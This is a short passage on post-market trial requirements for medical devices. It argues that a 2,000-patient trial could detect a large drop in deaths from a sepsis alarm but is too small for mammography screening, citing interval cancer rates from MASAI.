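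One proposal would require a device's maker to run a trial after the device goes on sale, at several hospitals, with at least 2,000 patients and outcomes that matter to patients. That could be enough to detect a large fall in deaths with a sepsis alarm, but it would be far too few for mammography, because 2,000 women would have only about three interval cancers at the rates seen in MASAI.
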